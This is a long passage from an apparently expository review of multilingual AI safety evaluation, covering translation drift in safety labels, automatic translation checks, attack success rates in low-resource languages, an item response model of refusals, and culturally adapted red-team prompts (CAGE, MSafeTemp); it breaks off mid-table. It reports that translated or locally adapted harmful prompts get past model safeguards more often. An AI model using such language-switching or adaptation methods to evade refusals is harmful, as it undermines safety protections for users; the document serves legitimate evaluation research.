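A large translation project from October 2026 shows how much repair this work can require. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test collections into 11 languages. They had a reasoning model propose three sets of translation instructions, tried each set with five translators on 70 items in Thai, and chose GPT-5-mini as the translator. The chosen instructions told it not to make prompts safer or more harmful.

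In the two collections for which the team tracked failures item by item, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the automatic checks. Failures in the project included broken formatting, missing parts of conversations and replies that looked like refusals. The team had GPT-4o retranslate the failed items from the English, which recovered 392 in the first round. Only four were still missing after later rounds, which the team did not fully log.

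### How often labels change

Al Sahili and colleagues then tested whether prompts kept their labels after translation. They had another model, Gemma-3-12B, classify 1,213 prompts from four safety collections as harmful or benign, in English and in all 11 translations. The model received one version at a time, so it could not compare them. Its labels for the translation and the English source matched in 92.6% of cases, ranging from about 91% in Persian to 94% in Russian. Of the prompts it classified as harmful in English, it classified 6.7% as benign after translation.

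It would be wrong to conclude that translation made 6.7% of the harmful prompts safe. Gemma agreed with the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, where translation played no part. If it made mistakes at that rate independently on each version, it would agree with itself on about 80% of perfect translations:

0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80

The actual figure of 92.6% is higher, so Gemma must have repeated many of its mistakes across languages. The remaining 7.4% could be translation errors, mistakes that Gemma did not repeat, or both. Gemma's agreement between English prompts and careful English paraphrases would be a useful baseline.

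After translation, Gemma moved benign prompts into the harmful class at least as readily as the reverse, so translation did not simply soften the prompts. Labels changed for 7.4% of all prompts but only 6.7% of those judged harmful in English, which means the rate for benign prompts must have been above 7.4%. This is what one would expect if Gemma was often unsure about borderline cases. Agreement was 99.2% on StrongREJECT, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and about 90% on the two collections that deliberately include borderline ones.

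Two other measures from the same study suggest less drift. Gemma's agreement with the datasets' own labels was about two percentage points lower on translations than on English, a drop that Al Sahili and colleagues treat as a rough indication of drift. When Gemma was given each translation next to its source, it rated 99.6% as preserving the intent or, for mathematics problems, the content, and only 0.3% of the safety and conversation items as softened. But model judges tend to be lenient in side-by-side comparisons, and one that is given the English request may rate a vague translation as preserving the intent. The estimates therefore range from 0.3% to 6.7%, and all come from one model.

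### The effect on a safety score

Suppose a team translates 1,000 harmful prompts and 67 become benign. The model being tested gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful prompts and answers every benign one. It therefore gives about 47 harmful answers to the 933 prompts that are still harmful, and 67 harmless answers to the rest.

The true attack success rate is 5%, the share of really harmful prompts that got harmful answers. If the team counts every answer as a successful attack, it gets about 114 successes out of 1,000, or 11.4%, more than double the true rate. If it counts only harmful answers, it gets 4.7%, slightly below the true rate.

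In general, let *d* be the share of prompts that became benign, *a* the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and *b* the share of benign prompts that the model answers. Then

rate counting every answer = (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

rate counting only harmful answers = (1 − *d*) × *a*

With *a* at 5% and *b* at 100%, the three estimates of drift give very different results:

| Share of prompts that became benign | Rate counting every answer | Rate counting only harmful answers |
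|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| 6.7% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

At 0.3% drift, the team could ignore the problem under either scoring rule. At 6.7%, counting every answer would make a model that is equally safe in both languages seem more than twice as vulnerable in the target language. The distortion is largest for safe models. With the same drift, a model that gives harmful answers to half of all harmful prompts would score about 53%, close to the true 50%.

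Tests of over-refusal have the opposite problem. If 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts become harmful in translation, a model that refuses all harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones will refuse about 49 of the prompts. Its over-refusal rate will appear to be 4.9%, although it was right to refuse the 20 that had become harmful.

Drift of this size cannot explain every difference between languages. In Al Sahili and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the harmful requests in one collection in English and 74% in Turkish. If 10% of the Turkish prompts had become benign and the model had answered all of them, its refusal rate would have fallen only to about 85%. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects the model's behaviour.

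### What automatic checks miss

Teams that translate thousands of prompts rely mostly on automatic checks. CultureGuard, for example, filters its translations before using them. The simplest checks cover only the format of the output. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 274 translations that had passed their format checks, 1.2% of those they audited, were still in English. Most came from a collection of short questions. A language detector can easily find such cases, but it does not measure whether text that was translated kept its meaning.

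In back-translation, a second system translates the prompt back into English, and the team compares the result with the original. The method needs no bilingual reviewers, which makes it attractive for low-resource languages. However, it adds the second system's mistakes to those of the first, and its reliability depends heavily on how the team compares the two English texts.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* compares the original with its back-translation by counting matching characters. This detects changed wording, but a small change in wording can reverse the intent and still score high. The score is twice the number of characters in matching stretches, divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the original is "She wants to help him" and the back-translation is "She wants to harm him", each sentence has 21 characters, of which 18 match, so the score is 36/42,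 or 0.86. "She would like to assist him" keeps the meaning but scores only 0.53.

Embedding similarity is meant to avoid this problem by comparing meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The team can compare the source directly with its translation or with a back-translation. Ge and colleagues did both. GPT-4o mini's back-translations from Tamil scored 80.5 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, higher than its back-translations from Chinese or Malay. Yet people rated its Tamil translations lowest. The comparison is rough, because the similarity scores came from 20 examples and the ratings from a separate sample of 200. But it fits the annotators' complaint that the Tamil translations kept the meaning but were less forceful.

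The direct comparison had a different weakness. Translations that annotators had chosen as references scored 72.9 in Malay but 30.8 in Tamil. A gap that large is probably due more to how well the embedding model handles Tamil than to the quality of the translations, so a team that set one cut-off for all languages would throw away good Tamil prompts.

Quality estimation uses a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation, without a reference translation. Al Sahili and colleagues used one called CometKiwi, which gave their translations an average score of 0.84. They used it only to rank items within a language, because its scores are not comparable between languages. Higher scores also did not mean higher label agreement. The two collections with the highest average score, both 0.858, had the lowest agreement between Gemma's labels. Borderline prompts are short and easy to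 translate well, but a slight shift in tone can change their label.

A model judge can assess intent directly, but its mistakes can change which prompts stay in the dataset. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a judge checked whether each test prompt kept the original's intent. It wrongly rejected 24 English prompts about copyright that were identical to the originals. The study required every version of a request to pass, so all 28 copyright requests at this stage dropped out of the analysis. In one of the most serious categories, chemical and biological harm, 14 of 17 requests dropped out because the judge returned empty replies, not because it found a fault in the translations.

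Using more than one judge makes such errors easier to find. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that use tools, used two judges to check whether each translated request kept its action, target and constraints. They approved between 86.5% and 100% of the requests. The researchers added a third judge for lower-resource languages and repeated part of the work with another translator, to see whether the choice of judges or translator affected their results. Judges can still miss the same errors, especially in slang that is rare in their training data.

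### Native review and LinguaSafe's loop

Native speakers can recognise a weakened insult or a coded term that every automatic measure misses. To build *AfriGuard*, a safety dataset in ten African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label each English prompt as safe or unsafe. They then translated the prompts with Google Translate, and reviewers checked the translations for artifacts, unnatural phrasing and changes in safe or unsafe intent, making corrections where needed. Because the labels came from the English prompts, only this review checked that they still applied to the translations.

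Many projects can afford to review only a sample. *IndicSafe* told its translators to flag untranslatable harmful phrases instead of sanitising them, but its reviewers checked only 50 to 100 prompts per language. If 2% of the prompts in a large dataset had changed label, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so 13% of the time. Al Sahili and colleagues plan a human review of ten safety prompts in each of 11 languages. Even if the 6.7% figure were right, they should expect only about seven changed labels in total, too few to compare languages.

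Reviewers can check every translation in a smaller dataset. For *Lost in Translation?* (2026), bilingual students checked and refined all 1,400 machine translations of harmful prompts into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* uses a standard system for marking translation errors, with a category for text that has become too vague or lost nuance. A reviewer could use that category to mark a softened threat, but the mark would not show whether the prompt had become harmless. Someone also has to judge the translated prompt for harm, preferably without seeing the English version or its label.

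*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic correction with human review. Google Translate or a language model produces the first translation. A model then lists the translation's errors as critical, major or minor and scores from 0 to 1 how well the translation serves the purpose of the safety test. If the score is too low, the model uses the list of errors to rewrite the translation. Native or near-native speakers review the results, and a second person checks at least 10% of them.

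This process produced the large reductions in errors mentioned earlier for Bengali and Malay. Those figures cover translation errors in general, so they do not show how many labels had changed before or after correction. The automatic part of the loop also depends on the model detecting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. A model that cannot interpret a slang term is unlikely to detect that a translation has lost it, so human reviewers have to catch the error.

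To avoid softening prompts, Ning and colleagues allow a rewritten prompt to be more harmful than the original, but not less. This can make the set harsher in some languages than in others, and a borderline harmless prompt could become harmful. The team reduced this risk by having four models and then human reviewers rate the severity of each item on a four-level scale, instead of relying only on a harmful or harmless label from the English source. The instructions also let the model refuse a prompt as too dangerous to rewrite by returning a fixed sentence. These refusals are easy to find, but the team still has to translate the prompts some other way or lose them.

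## What attack success rates on translated prompts measure

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Yong, Menghini and Bach that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Such a gap may reflect weaker safety training outside English, as researchers often conclude, but the model may also have misunderstood the requests, or the translations may have changed them. The attack success rate combines these effects and also depends on the choice of prompts, since some are much harder to refuse than others.

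### Refusing a request and failing to understand it

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three open models on 572 translated harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba prompts, which the paper attributes to a critical lack of refusal ability in that language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) measured how often models understood the prompts they were given. The same Llama model understood 82% of the English prompts and 8% of the Yoruba prompts, and gave helpful answers to only 3% of the Yoruba prompts.

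The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable. But a model that understands so little Yoruba is unlikely to have given useful answers to four-fifths of the harmful requests. Many of the "compliant" answers were probably irrelevant text that contained no refusal.

Confused answers can raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on how a study scores them. They make a model look dangerous if the study counts every answer that is not a refusal as a success, but safe if it counts only harmful answers.

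The main judge in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* labelled real refusals, misunderstandings and unusable text as non-harmful, so the paper used an automated audit to separate them. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers to English requests, but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. If 10 of 100 answers were harmful both in English and in the language with the lowest refusal share, the attack success rate would be 10% in each, but the model would have refused about 63 of the English requests and only about 21 of the others.

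Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found a similar pattern when they sent single translated requests in four African languages to commercial models. They sorted the answers into harmful, safe, and unrelated or nonsensical. The proportions of the three types differed by language (p < 0.001). When they merged the safe and unrelated answers, language had no statistically significant effect on the proportion of harmful answers (p = 0.089). With only 47 prompts, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in safety, but it shows that language affected whether the answers made sense.

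One way to check comprehension is to send matched harmless requests in the same language. *SpeechJBB* (2026) did this with models that take spoken requests. In a more difficult language condition, the share of harmless requests that models answered fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models evidently understood less, yet the share of harmful requests that got an on-topic harmful answer rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Poor comprehension cannot explain this increase, because a model must understand a request to give an on-topic answer.

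Another option is to score only the prompts that a model understood. This can change which model looks safer, as in this invented example with 100 translated harmful prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts understood | 90 | 30 |
| Harmful answers | 18 | 9 |
| Rate over all prompts | 18% | 9% |
| Rate over understood prompts | 20% | 30% |

Model B looks twice as safe as model A over all prompts, but less safe over the prompts that each model understood. The rate over all prompts is the better guide to how often such requests lead to harm in practice. The rate over understood prompts is meant to show how well a model refuses requests it understands. However, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out that language influences which prompts a model understands, so the two models' rates cover different populations of prompts. The 30 that model B understood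 may be the shortest and most blatant, while model A's 90 would include many that are harder to judge. Scoring only the prompts that both models understood would make the comparison fairer but leave out the prompts on which they differ most.

### An item response model of refusals

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and colleagues at Stanford University, tries to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A score of 60% could mean that the pupil is weak or that the exam is hard. When many pupils answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. In this study the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

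The team used MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages. It tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them under several settings for how randomly they choose words, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the team counted 4 and 5 as safe. The team left out the 0.7% of responses that were missing, irrelevant or incoherent.

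The formula for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability. The first bracket is the model's safety and the second is the difficulty of the prompt. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. The four main parameters are *θ*, *β*, *γ* and *τ*. The other two, *δ* and *α*, let a model's safety vary by language and let some prompts distinguish between models more sharply than others.

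| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | The model's general safety | 1.2 |
| *δ* | Change in this model's safety in this language | −0.2 |
| *β* | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English | 0.3 |
| *γ* | Extra difficulty of the language for all prompts | 0.1 |
| *τ* | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0.46 |
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | 2.7 |

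The example values are invented, except that *α* is close to the study's average of 2.72 and 0.46 is the median size of *τ* in its data. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition, so the calculation is 2.7 × (1.2 − 0.3) = 2.43. That gives a 91.9% chance of a safe response and an 8.1% chance of an unsafe one. In the other language it is

2.7 × [(1.2 − 0.2) − (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.46)] = 0.378

which gives a 40.7% chance of an unsafe response. Adding *δ* alone to the English calculation raises the chance from 8.1% to 13.1%, adding *γ* raises it to 16.5%, and *τ* accounts for the rest.

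A *δ* of −0.76 would also give 40.7% if the translation were perfect and the language no harder than English. Telling the two cases apart requires a pattern of results across models and prompts. If one model does worse on every Bengali prompt, the difference goes into *δ*. If all models do worse on every Bengali prompt, it goes into *γ*, and if they all do worse on just one prompt, it goes into *τ*.

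To separate *γ* from *τ*, the method needs some prompts whose relative difficulty is the same in every language. The team chose the 40 prompts whose results varied least between languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other 275, it used a statistical assumption that shrinks most *τ* values towards zero unless the data strongly support larger ones.

### When English is the least safe language

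Overall attack success rates ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one of xAI's Grok configurations. English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the number of models is more informative. When the team used one configuration per model, English was least safe for six of the 16 models. Many GPT models had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

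The Grok configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Poor comprehension could make them look safer in Bengali, so the team had GPT-4.1-mini check the responses for signs that the model had not understood the language. It found such signs in 2.2% of responses across the three low-resource languages, and in about 4% in Javanese, the highest of the three. Excluding those responses changed the unsafe response rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English remained 6 to 9 points higher than in the low-resource languages.

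This check would miss some misunderstandings because it counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, even if the model had recognised only one alarming word in an otherwise unclear prompt. But the team also read 300 prompts and their responses from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed harmful answers in English and short refusals in low-resource languages. The pattern also extends beyond closed models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models in 59 languages and found that a Llama model was least safe in English.

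The Stanford team also hid some of the results and tried to predict which responses were safe. On the measure it used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language's average safety rate scored 0.53, so language alone was almost useless for prediction. A model's average scored 0.70, the average for each prompt in each language scored 0.89, and the full formula scored 0.94. When the team hid an entire language, the formula still scored 0.875, using only data on the models and prompts from the other languages. When the team hid an entire family of models, the formula scored 0.834, below the 0.863 scored by a simple table of averages for each prompt and language.

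The choice of prompts can reverse a comparison between languages. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that high-resource languages were safer on ordinary harmful requests but more vulnerable on adversarial ones. MultiJail also contains some prompts that are hardly harmful. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the English wording, it rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly open to a benign reading. Answering one of these is much weaker evidence about a model's safety than answering a plainly dangerous request.

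### Translation quality and the outliers

Better translations had slightly smaller prompt-specific gaps. The correlation between translation quality and *τ* was about −0.10, so quality explained about 1% of the variance in *τ*.

A bad translation can still have a sizeable effect. Among the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations that native speakers rated, the 40 poor or unintelligible ones had an average *τ* of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. In the worked example, a difference of that size would raise the chance of an unsafe response from 8% to about 23%. But only 4% of the rated translations were that bad, so they explain little of the overall variation.

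The 50 translations with the largest gaps included six severe mistranslations, when the team would have expected about two by chance. One Bengali translation turned illegal drugs into medicine, and another turned a slang verb for starting a car without its key into "warm". GPT-5.2 scored only 43% of the responses to the Bengali car prompt as safe, although the translation had lost most of the harmful meaning. Some models may have guessed the original meaning, while others may have answered the harmless question. The scoring scale had no obvious place for a helpful answer to a harmless request. If GPT-5.2 marked such answers as unsafe, part of the gap is a scoring error caused by label drift.

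The car prompt also shows a problem with using English as the baseline. It accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. Because *τ* is a difference from English, even good translations will show a large gap if nearly every model refuses the English prompt, perhaps because the models strongly associate the slang with theft. The verb may also have been mistranslated in all seven languages, since slang often has no close equivalent. But the Thai version, which is not among the six severe mistranslations, had a *τ* of 7.9, close to the Bengali version's 8.2.

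That one prompt also affects the study's conclusion about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps are concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and suggest that models transfer physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones. Theft has the highest average among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.02 over 18 cases, but seven of those cases are the car prompt. Without them, theft averages about 2.1 over the other 11, slightly below discrimination at 2.17, and no longer supports the pattern. Weapons remain higher, at 2.70.

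### The case against translation artifacts

Zhang and colleagues give three arguments against the idea that the differences between languages are artifacts of translated prompts being too unlike the models' training text.

They argue that if translated wording weakened refusals, models should be less safe outside English, but 22 configurations were least safe in English. This is strong evidence against artifacts that only weaken refusals. But translation can also soften a request, which would make the other languages look safer. MultiJail's prompts were written in English to test models in English and may work best in that language.

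On XSafety, the second dataset the team tested, English was again the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations. The paper describes both datasets as written in English and then translated, but Wang and colleagues, who built XSafety, say most of its original prompts were Chinese. Its English prompts are therefore mostly translations too, which makes the result better evidence than the paper suggests. However, eight GPT configurations replaced eight Grok configurations in the group where English was least safe. For those eight Grok configurations, it remains possible that MultiJail's prompts work best in English.

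Giving every model the same translations does not ensure that flaws in the prompts affect all model families equally, because models differ greatly in how well they understand the same text. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and Qwen3 32B only 8%. A clumsy sentence might confuse one model but not the other, and the formula would attribute the difference to *δ*, a change in the model's safety.

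Neuwinger and colleagues found that models can differ considerably on the same translated prompts. The open model Olmo-32B gave harmful answers to 17.6% of the prompts in Albanian and 7.5% in Chinese, while Llama-70B gave them to 5.1% in Albanian and 12.2% in Chinese. Differences in safety training or comprehension could cause this. Comprehension is a less likely explanation for Grok than for models in general, because Grok's rate of misunderstanding was low.

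The remaining argument is that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in *τ*. It is the weakest of the three, because *τ* contains only differences between prompts. If every Bengali translation is a little too formal, the effect goes into *γ* instead. The 40 prompts that fix the scale would not reveal it, because they would have the same flaw. Translationese is likely to have this kind of widespread effect. The assumption that shrinks small gaps towards zero could also hide many minor effects of translation.

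The choice of those 40 prompts matters too. The team tested its selection method on simulated data in which it knew which prompts had gaps. When half of the prompts had gaps, all in the same direction, 60% of the selected prompts had one, worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. In simulations that resembled the real data, the share ranged from 3% to 27%. The method therefore works reasonably well when translation makes some prompts harder to refuse and others easier, but poorly when it shifts most of them in the same direction.

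Automatic quality scores also do not show whether a translated request is still harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes this limitation of CometKiwi, one of the measures in the Stanford study. In the Stanford data, the average correlation between automatic scores and native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese. The native speakers' ratings had an even weaker relationship with *τ* (−0.01), so noise in the automatic scores does not fully explain the weak relationship. Most translations received high ratings, and this lack of variation makes any correlation harder to detect.

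Severe mistranslation is therefore unlikely to explain why English was the least safe language for some models. The study does not establish how much of the general difference between languages comes from translated style. The team says that prompts written by native speakers and matched across languages would settle this, but that no existing dataset fully meets its criteria.

### Comparing many languages

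*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a study of 79 languages by Welo Data, a company that sells language data, found that unsafe responses were in some cases four to five times as common as in English. The odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate in the Indo-European languages were 10%, it would be about 15% to 17% in the other two families. Word order had no meaningful effect, and Welo Data attributes the differences to how much data the models have in each family.

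The quality of machine translation also depends on how much data a language has, so the language families with the least data are likely to have the worst translations. Marx and Dunaiski scored back-translations of their prompts with BLEU, which measures matching words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. Afrikaans, an Indo-European language, scored 0.67, while three Niger-Congo languages, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa, scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

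A ranking of language families by attack success rate may therefore partly reflect translation quality. Garbled prompts tend to produce irrelevant answers, so whether they raise or lower the measured rate again depends on the scoring rule. Marx and Dunaiski also measured a higher rate in human-led testing (75.8%) than with machine-translated prompts (59.8%), although the rate rose by 15 points even in English, which needed no translation.

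Models can also loop or produce gibberish. Neuwinger and colleagues report that the open model Apertus-70B gets stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Its 9.0% attack success rate in Amharic is therefore based only on the minority of responses they could score, which are not a random sample. This rate does not show that the model is safer in Amharic than in Albanian, where its rate is 19.5%.

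The evidence of a real safety gap is better where translation is reliable. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) introduced M-ALERT, a translated benchmark with 75,000 prompts in five European languages. On prompts about tax crime, 100% of Llama 3's answers were safe in English but only 67.7% in Italian. The team manually reviewed examples of such differences, found both the translations and the scoring accurate, and concluded that inconsistent safety behaviour mattered more than translation errors. That conclusion is reasonable for Italian, which has plenty of training data and good machine translation, but it may not hold for Yoruba or Amharic.

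*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test that included low-resource languages. One open model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave between five and eight in each of five other languages, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%) overall. Zero out of 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%. Filtering the prompts by whether translators agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 points, so obvious translation errors probably don't explain the whole gap. The Yoruba result is less certain because no Yoruba speaker checked the responses that a model labelled unsafe. The study also dropped a set of copyright prompts after finding that they measured the model's capability rather than its safety.

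*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of harmful prompts. Literal translations and culturally adapted prompts in the same language had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations associated with safety in English. If literal wording were the main problem, the adapted prompts would probably be closer to the English ones. The evidence is correlational, so it does not show that this weak connection causes unsafe answers.

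None of these studies compares two independent translations of the same safety test across many languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on general language modelling, argues that a fair measure should rank languages in the same order whichever translation it uses. It checks this with two independent German translations of the same English texts. Safety researchers could likewise have two teams translate their prompts separately. If a model were less safe in Bengali than in Thai with one translation but safer with the other, the difference between the languages would be too small to separate from the effect of the choice of translator.

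## Direct translation compared with local adaptation

Several research teams have tested whether locally adapted prompts draw harmful answers from models more often than direct translations do, and their results conflict. In a comparison in four Asian languages, adapted prompts drew harmful answers more often from every model. In a larger test in 58 languages, adapted prompts drew them less often from most models.

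### How CAGE adapts a prompt

In *CAGE*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe a method that keeps the purpose of an English red-team prompt but replaces its content. They argue that many threats depend on local law and history, so translating English prompts would not produce them. Burning a flag, for example, is legal expression in some countries and a crime in others.

The method starts with seed prompts from six English red-team collections. Six language models sort the prompts into narrow types of harm within 12 broad categories. The team keeps only the prompts that all six models label the same way, and people check the final labels.

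Next, a model rewrites each prompt as a "semantic mold", in which labelled slots replace the specific content. A sentence about rumours that world leaders colonised Mars in 2023 becomes "There are rumors that [Fake Event] in [Time]". Every category has required and optional slots. For example, a discrimination prompt must contain a target group and an attribute, but a situation is optional. To choose the required slots, the team read the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Meta and more than 100 seed prompts per category. If a seed lacks a required element, the model is supposed to add it at this stage.

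A model then fills the slots with local material and writes the prompt in the target language. For crimes and privacy violations, the material comes from legislation, decrees and court decisions. For hate and toxic language, a program collects trending topics from news sites and online communities, and a pass-or-fail check removes irrelevant text such as advertisements. A Korean version of the Mars sentence might describe a rumour that parliament will abolish *jeonse* deposits next spring. The mold does not fix the word order, so the model can build a new sentence around the local content.

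Kim and colleagues used this method to make KorSET, a Korean benchmark with 8,161 prompts. They report that its prompts succeeded more often than direct translations. They also applied the method to Khmer.

### The comparison in four languages

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, tested the method in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. (This is a separate study from XL-SafetyBench.) They made 500 pairs of prompts in each language, with a direct translation and a CAGE adaptation of the same English seed in every pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions. The team sent them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer violated the policy for its category of harm. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the four models:

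| Language | Direct translation | Local adaptation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 |

Adapted prompts had a higher rate than translated prompts in all 16 combinations of model and language, by an average of 9.3 points. The increase ranged from 2.6 points for EXAONE in Khmer to 18.6 for Gemma in the same language. Gemma had the lowest rates on translated prompts in every language and the largest average increase, at about 15 points, so a developer who tested only on translations would have underestimated Gemma's rate the most.

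Adapted prompts also had the higher rate in 44 of the 48 combinations of category and language. The exceptions were Korean misinformation (down 15.5 points), Khmer illegal activities (down 9.2), Korean requests for an organisation's sensitive information (down 3.0) and Japanese illegal activities (down 1.5).

Choi and colleagues use the category results to profile each country's risks, with sexual content and toxic language prominent in Japan and crime and security in Korea. These profiles are less certain than the overall result. If the categories were equal in size, each would contain about 42 pairs per language, or 167 answers per version from the four models. For two rates near 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly ten percentage points either way. Many of the differences between countries are no larger than that and could be due to chance. The 44 increases out of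 48 are much less likely to be.

The study has other weaknesses. All three authors work for Datumo, whose safety team developed CAGE, so they have an interest in its success. Experts in each language and culture collected the local material and reviewed the adapted prompts, but a model wrote the prompts, and they may not resemble what people in these countries would type. The results also depend on a single model judge, and the team reports no human check of the judge's verdicts in the four languages.

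The Khmer results show why such a check matters. GPT-4.1 counted 68.2% of EXAONE's answers to translated Khmer prompts as violations, compared with 25.4% in Korean, the language EXAONE specialises in. EXAONE may lack safety training in Khmer, but it may also have misunderstood many of the prompts and given confused answers that GPT-4.1 misclassified.

### What else changed in the adapted prompts

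Choi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets entirely to cultural content, because both sets come from the same seeds and the same model. But the adapted prompts also went through the rewriting stage that supplies missing elements, while the translations were made directly from the English seeds. Experts then reviewed the adapted prompts for naturalness and intent, and Choi and colleagues mention no such review for the translations.

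GPT-4.1 scored all the prompts for cultural depth on a scale from 0 to 3. Translations averaged 0.17, while the averages for adaptations ranged from 1.40 in Thai to 2.51 in Khmer. It also scored how completely each prompt filled the slots for its category:

score = 5 × (0.8 × share of required slots filled + 0.2 × share of optional slots filled)

A prompt scores 2 if it fills one of two required slots and no optional ones, and 4.5 if it fills both required slots and one of two optional ones. Japanese prompts in the toxic-language category averaged 0.56 as translations and 4.25 as adaptations. Most of those translations must have left required slots empty, so a model's harmless answer to one of them may be unrelated to culture.

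Incomplete prompts cannot explain the whole result, though. In five of the 12 Thai categories, adapted prompts filled the slots slightly less completely than translations did, but the attack success rate still rose by an average of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 in the other seven. Cultural depth does not predict the size of the increase. Adaptation added the most depth in Khmer and the least in Thai, but the attack success rate rose more in Thai. The comparison is good evidence that CAGE's prompts get harmful answers from these four models more often than translations do, but it does not show which part of the process causes the difference.

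### MSafeTemp's localised prompts

In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues released MSafeTemp, a collection built by filling slots in translated templates. Its localisation changes much less than CAGE's. For each language, a model writes a "cultural card" that lists local groups, organisations, places, events and public figures, typically about 37 names in all. Another model checks the cards, and the team reviewed by hand only those for a few languages its members knew.

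A model judge then decides whether any name on the card suits a slot in a translated template. It rejects names that make no historical sense in the sentence or that turn a victim into a perpetrator. It accepted only 27% of the templates made from 200 direct harmful requests in HarmBench, an English safety test. A model then inserts the local name into the accepted templates and may rephrase the sentence around it.

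The team compared translated prompts, which have generic fillings, with localised ones in 58 languages. These are the average attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Model | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-32B | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-70B | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-31B | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% |

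Localisation clearly lowered the rate for five of the seven models and raised it for Apertus-8B. On prompts from a second collection, WildGuardMix, it lowered the rate for six models, including Apertus-8B, and made almost no difference for Olmo.

Some of these drops may come from the choice of prompts. The translated rates in the table are nearly identical to the models' averages over all translated prompts, including the roughly three-quarters of templates that had no localised version. This suggests that the two columns cover different requests, although the paper describes the test as a comparison between versions of the same templates. If requests that can include a local name are easier to refuse, localised prompts would look weaker even if the name had no effect.

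### Separating local names from rephrasing

A smaller test in 12 languages avoids this problem by comparing three versions of the same requests. The first has a generic filling. The second has a local name, and the model could rephrase the request freely. The third has the same local name, but the model could change the wording only where grammar required it.

| Version | Apertus-8B | Olmo-32B |
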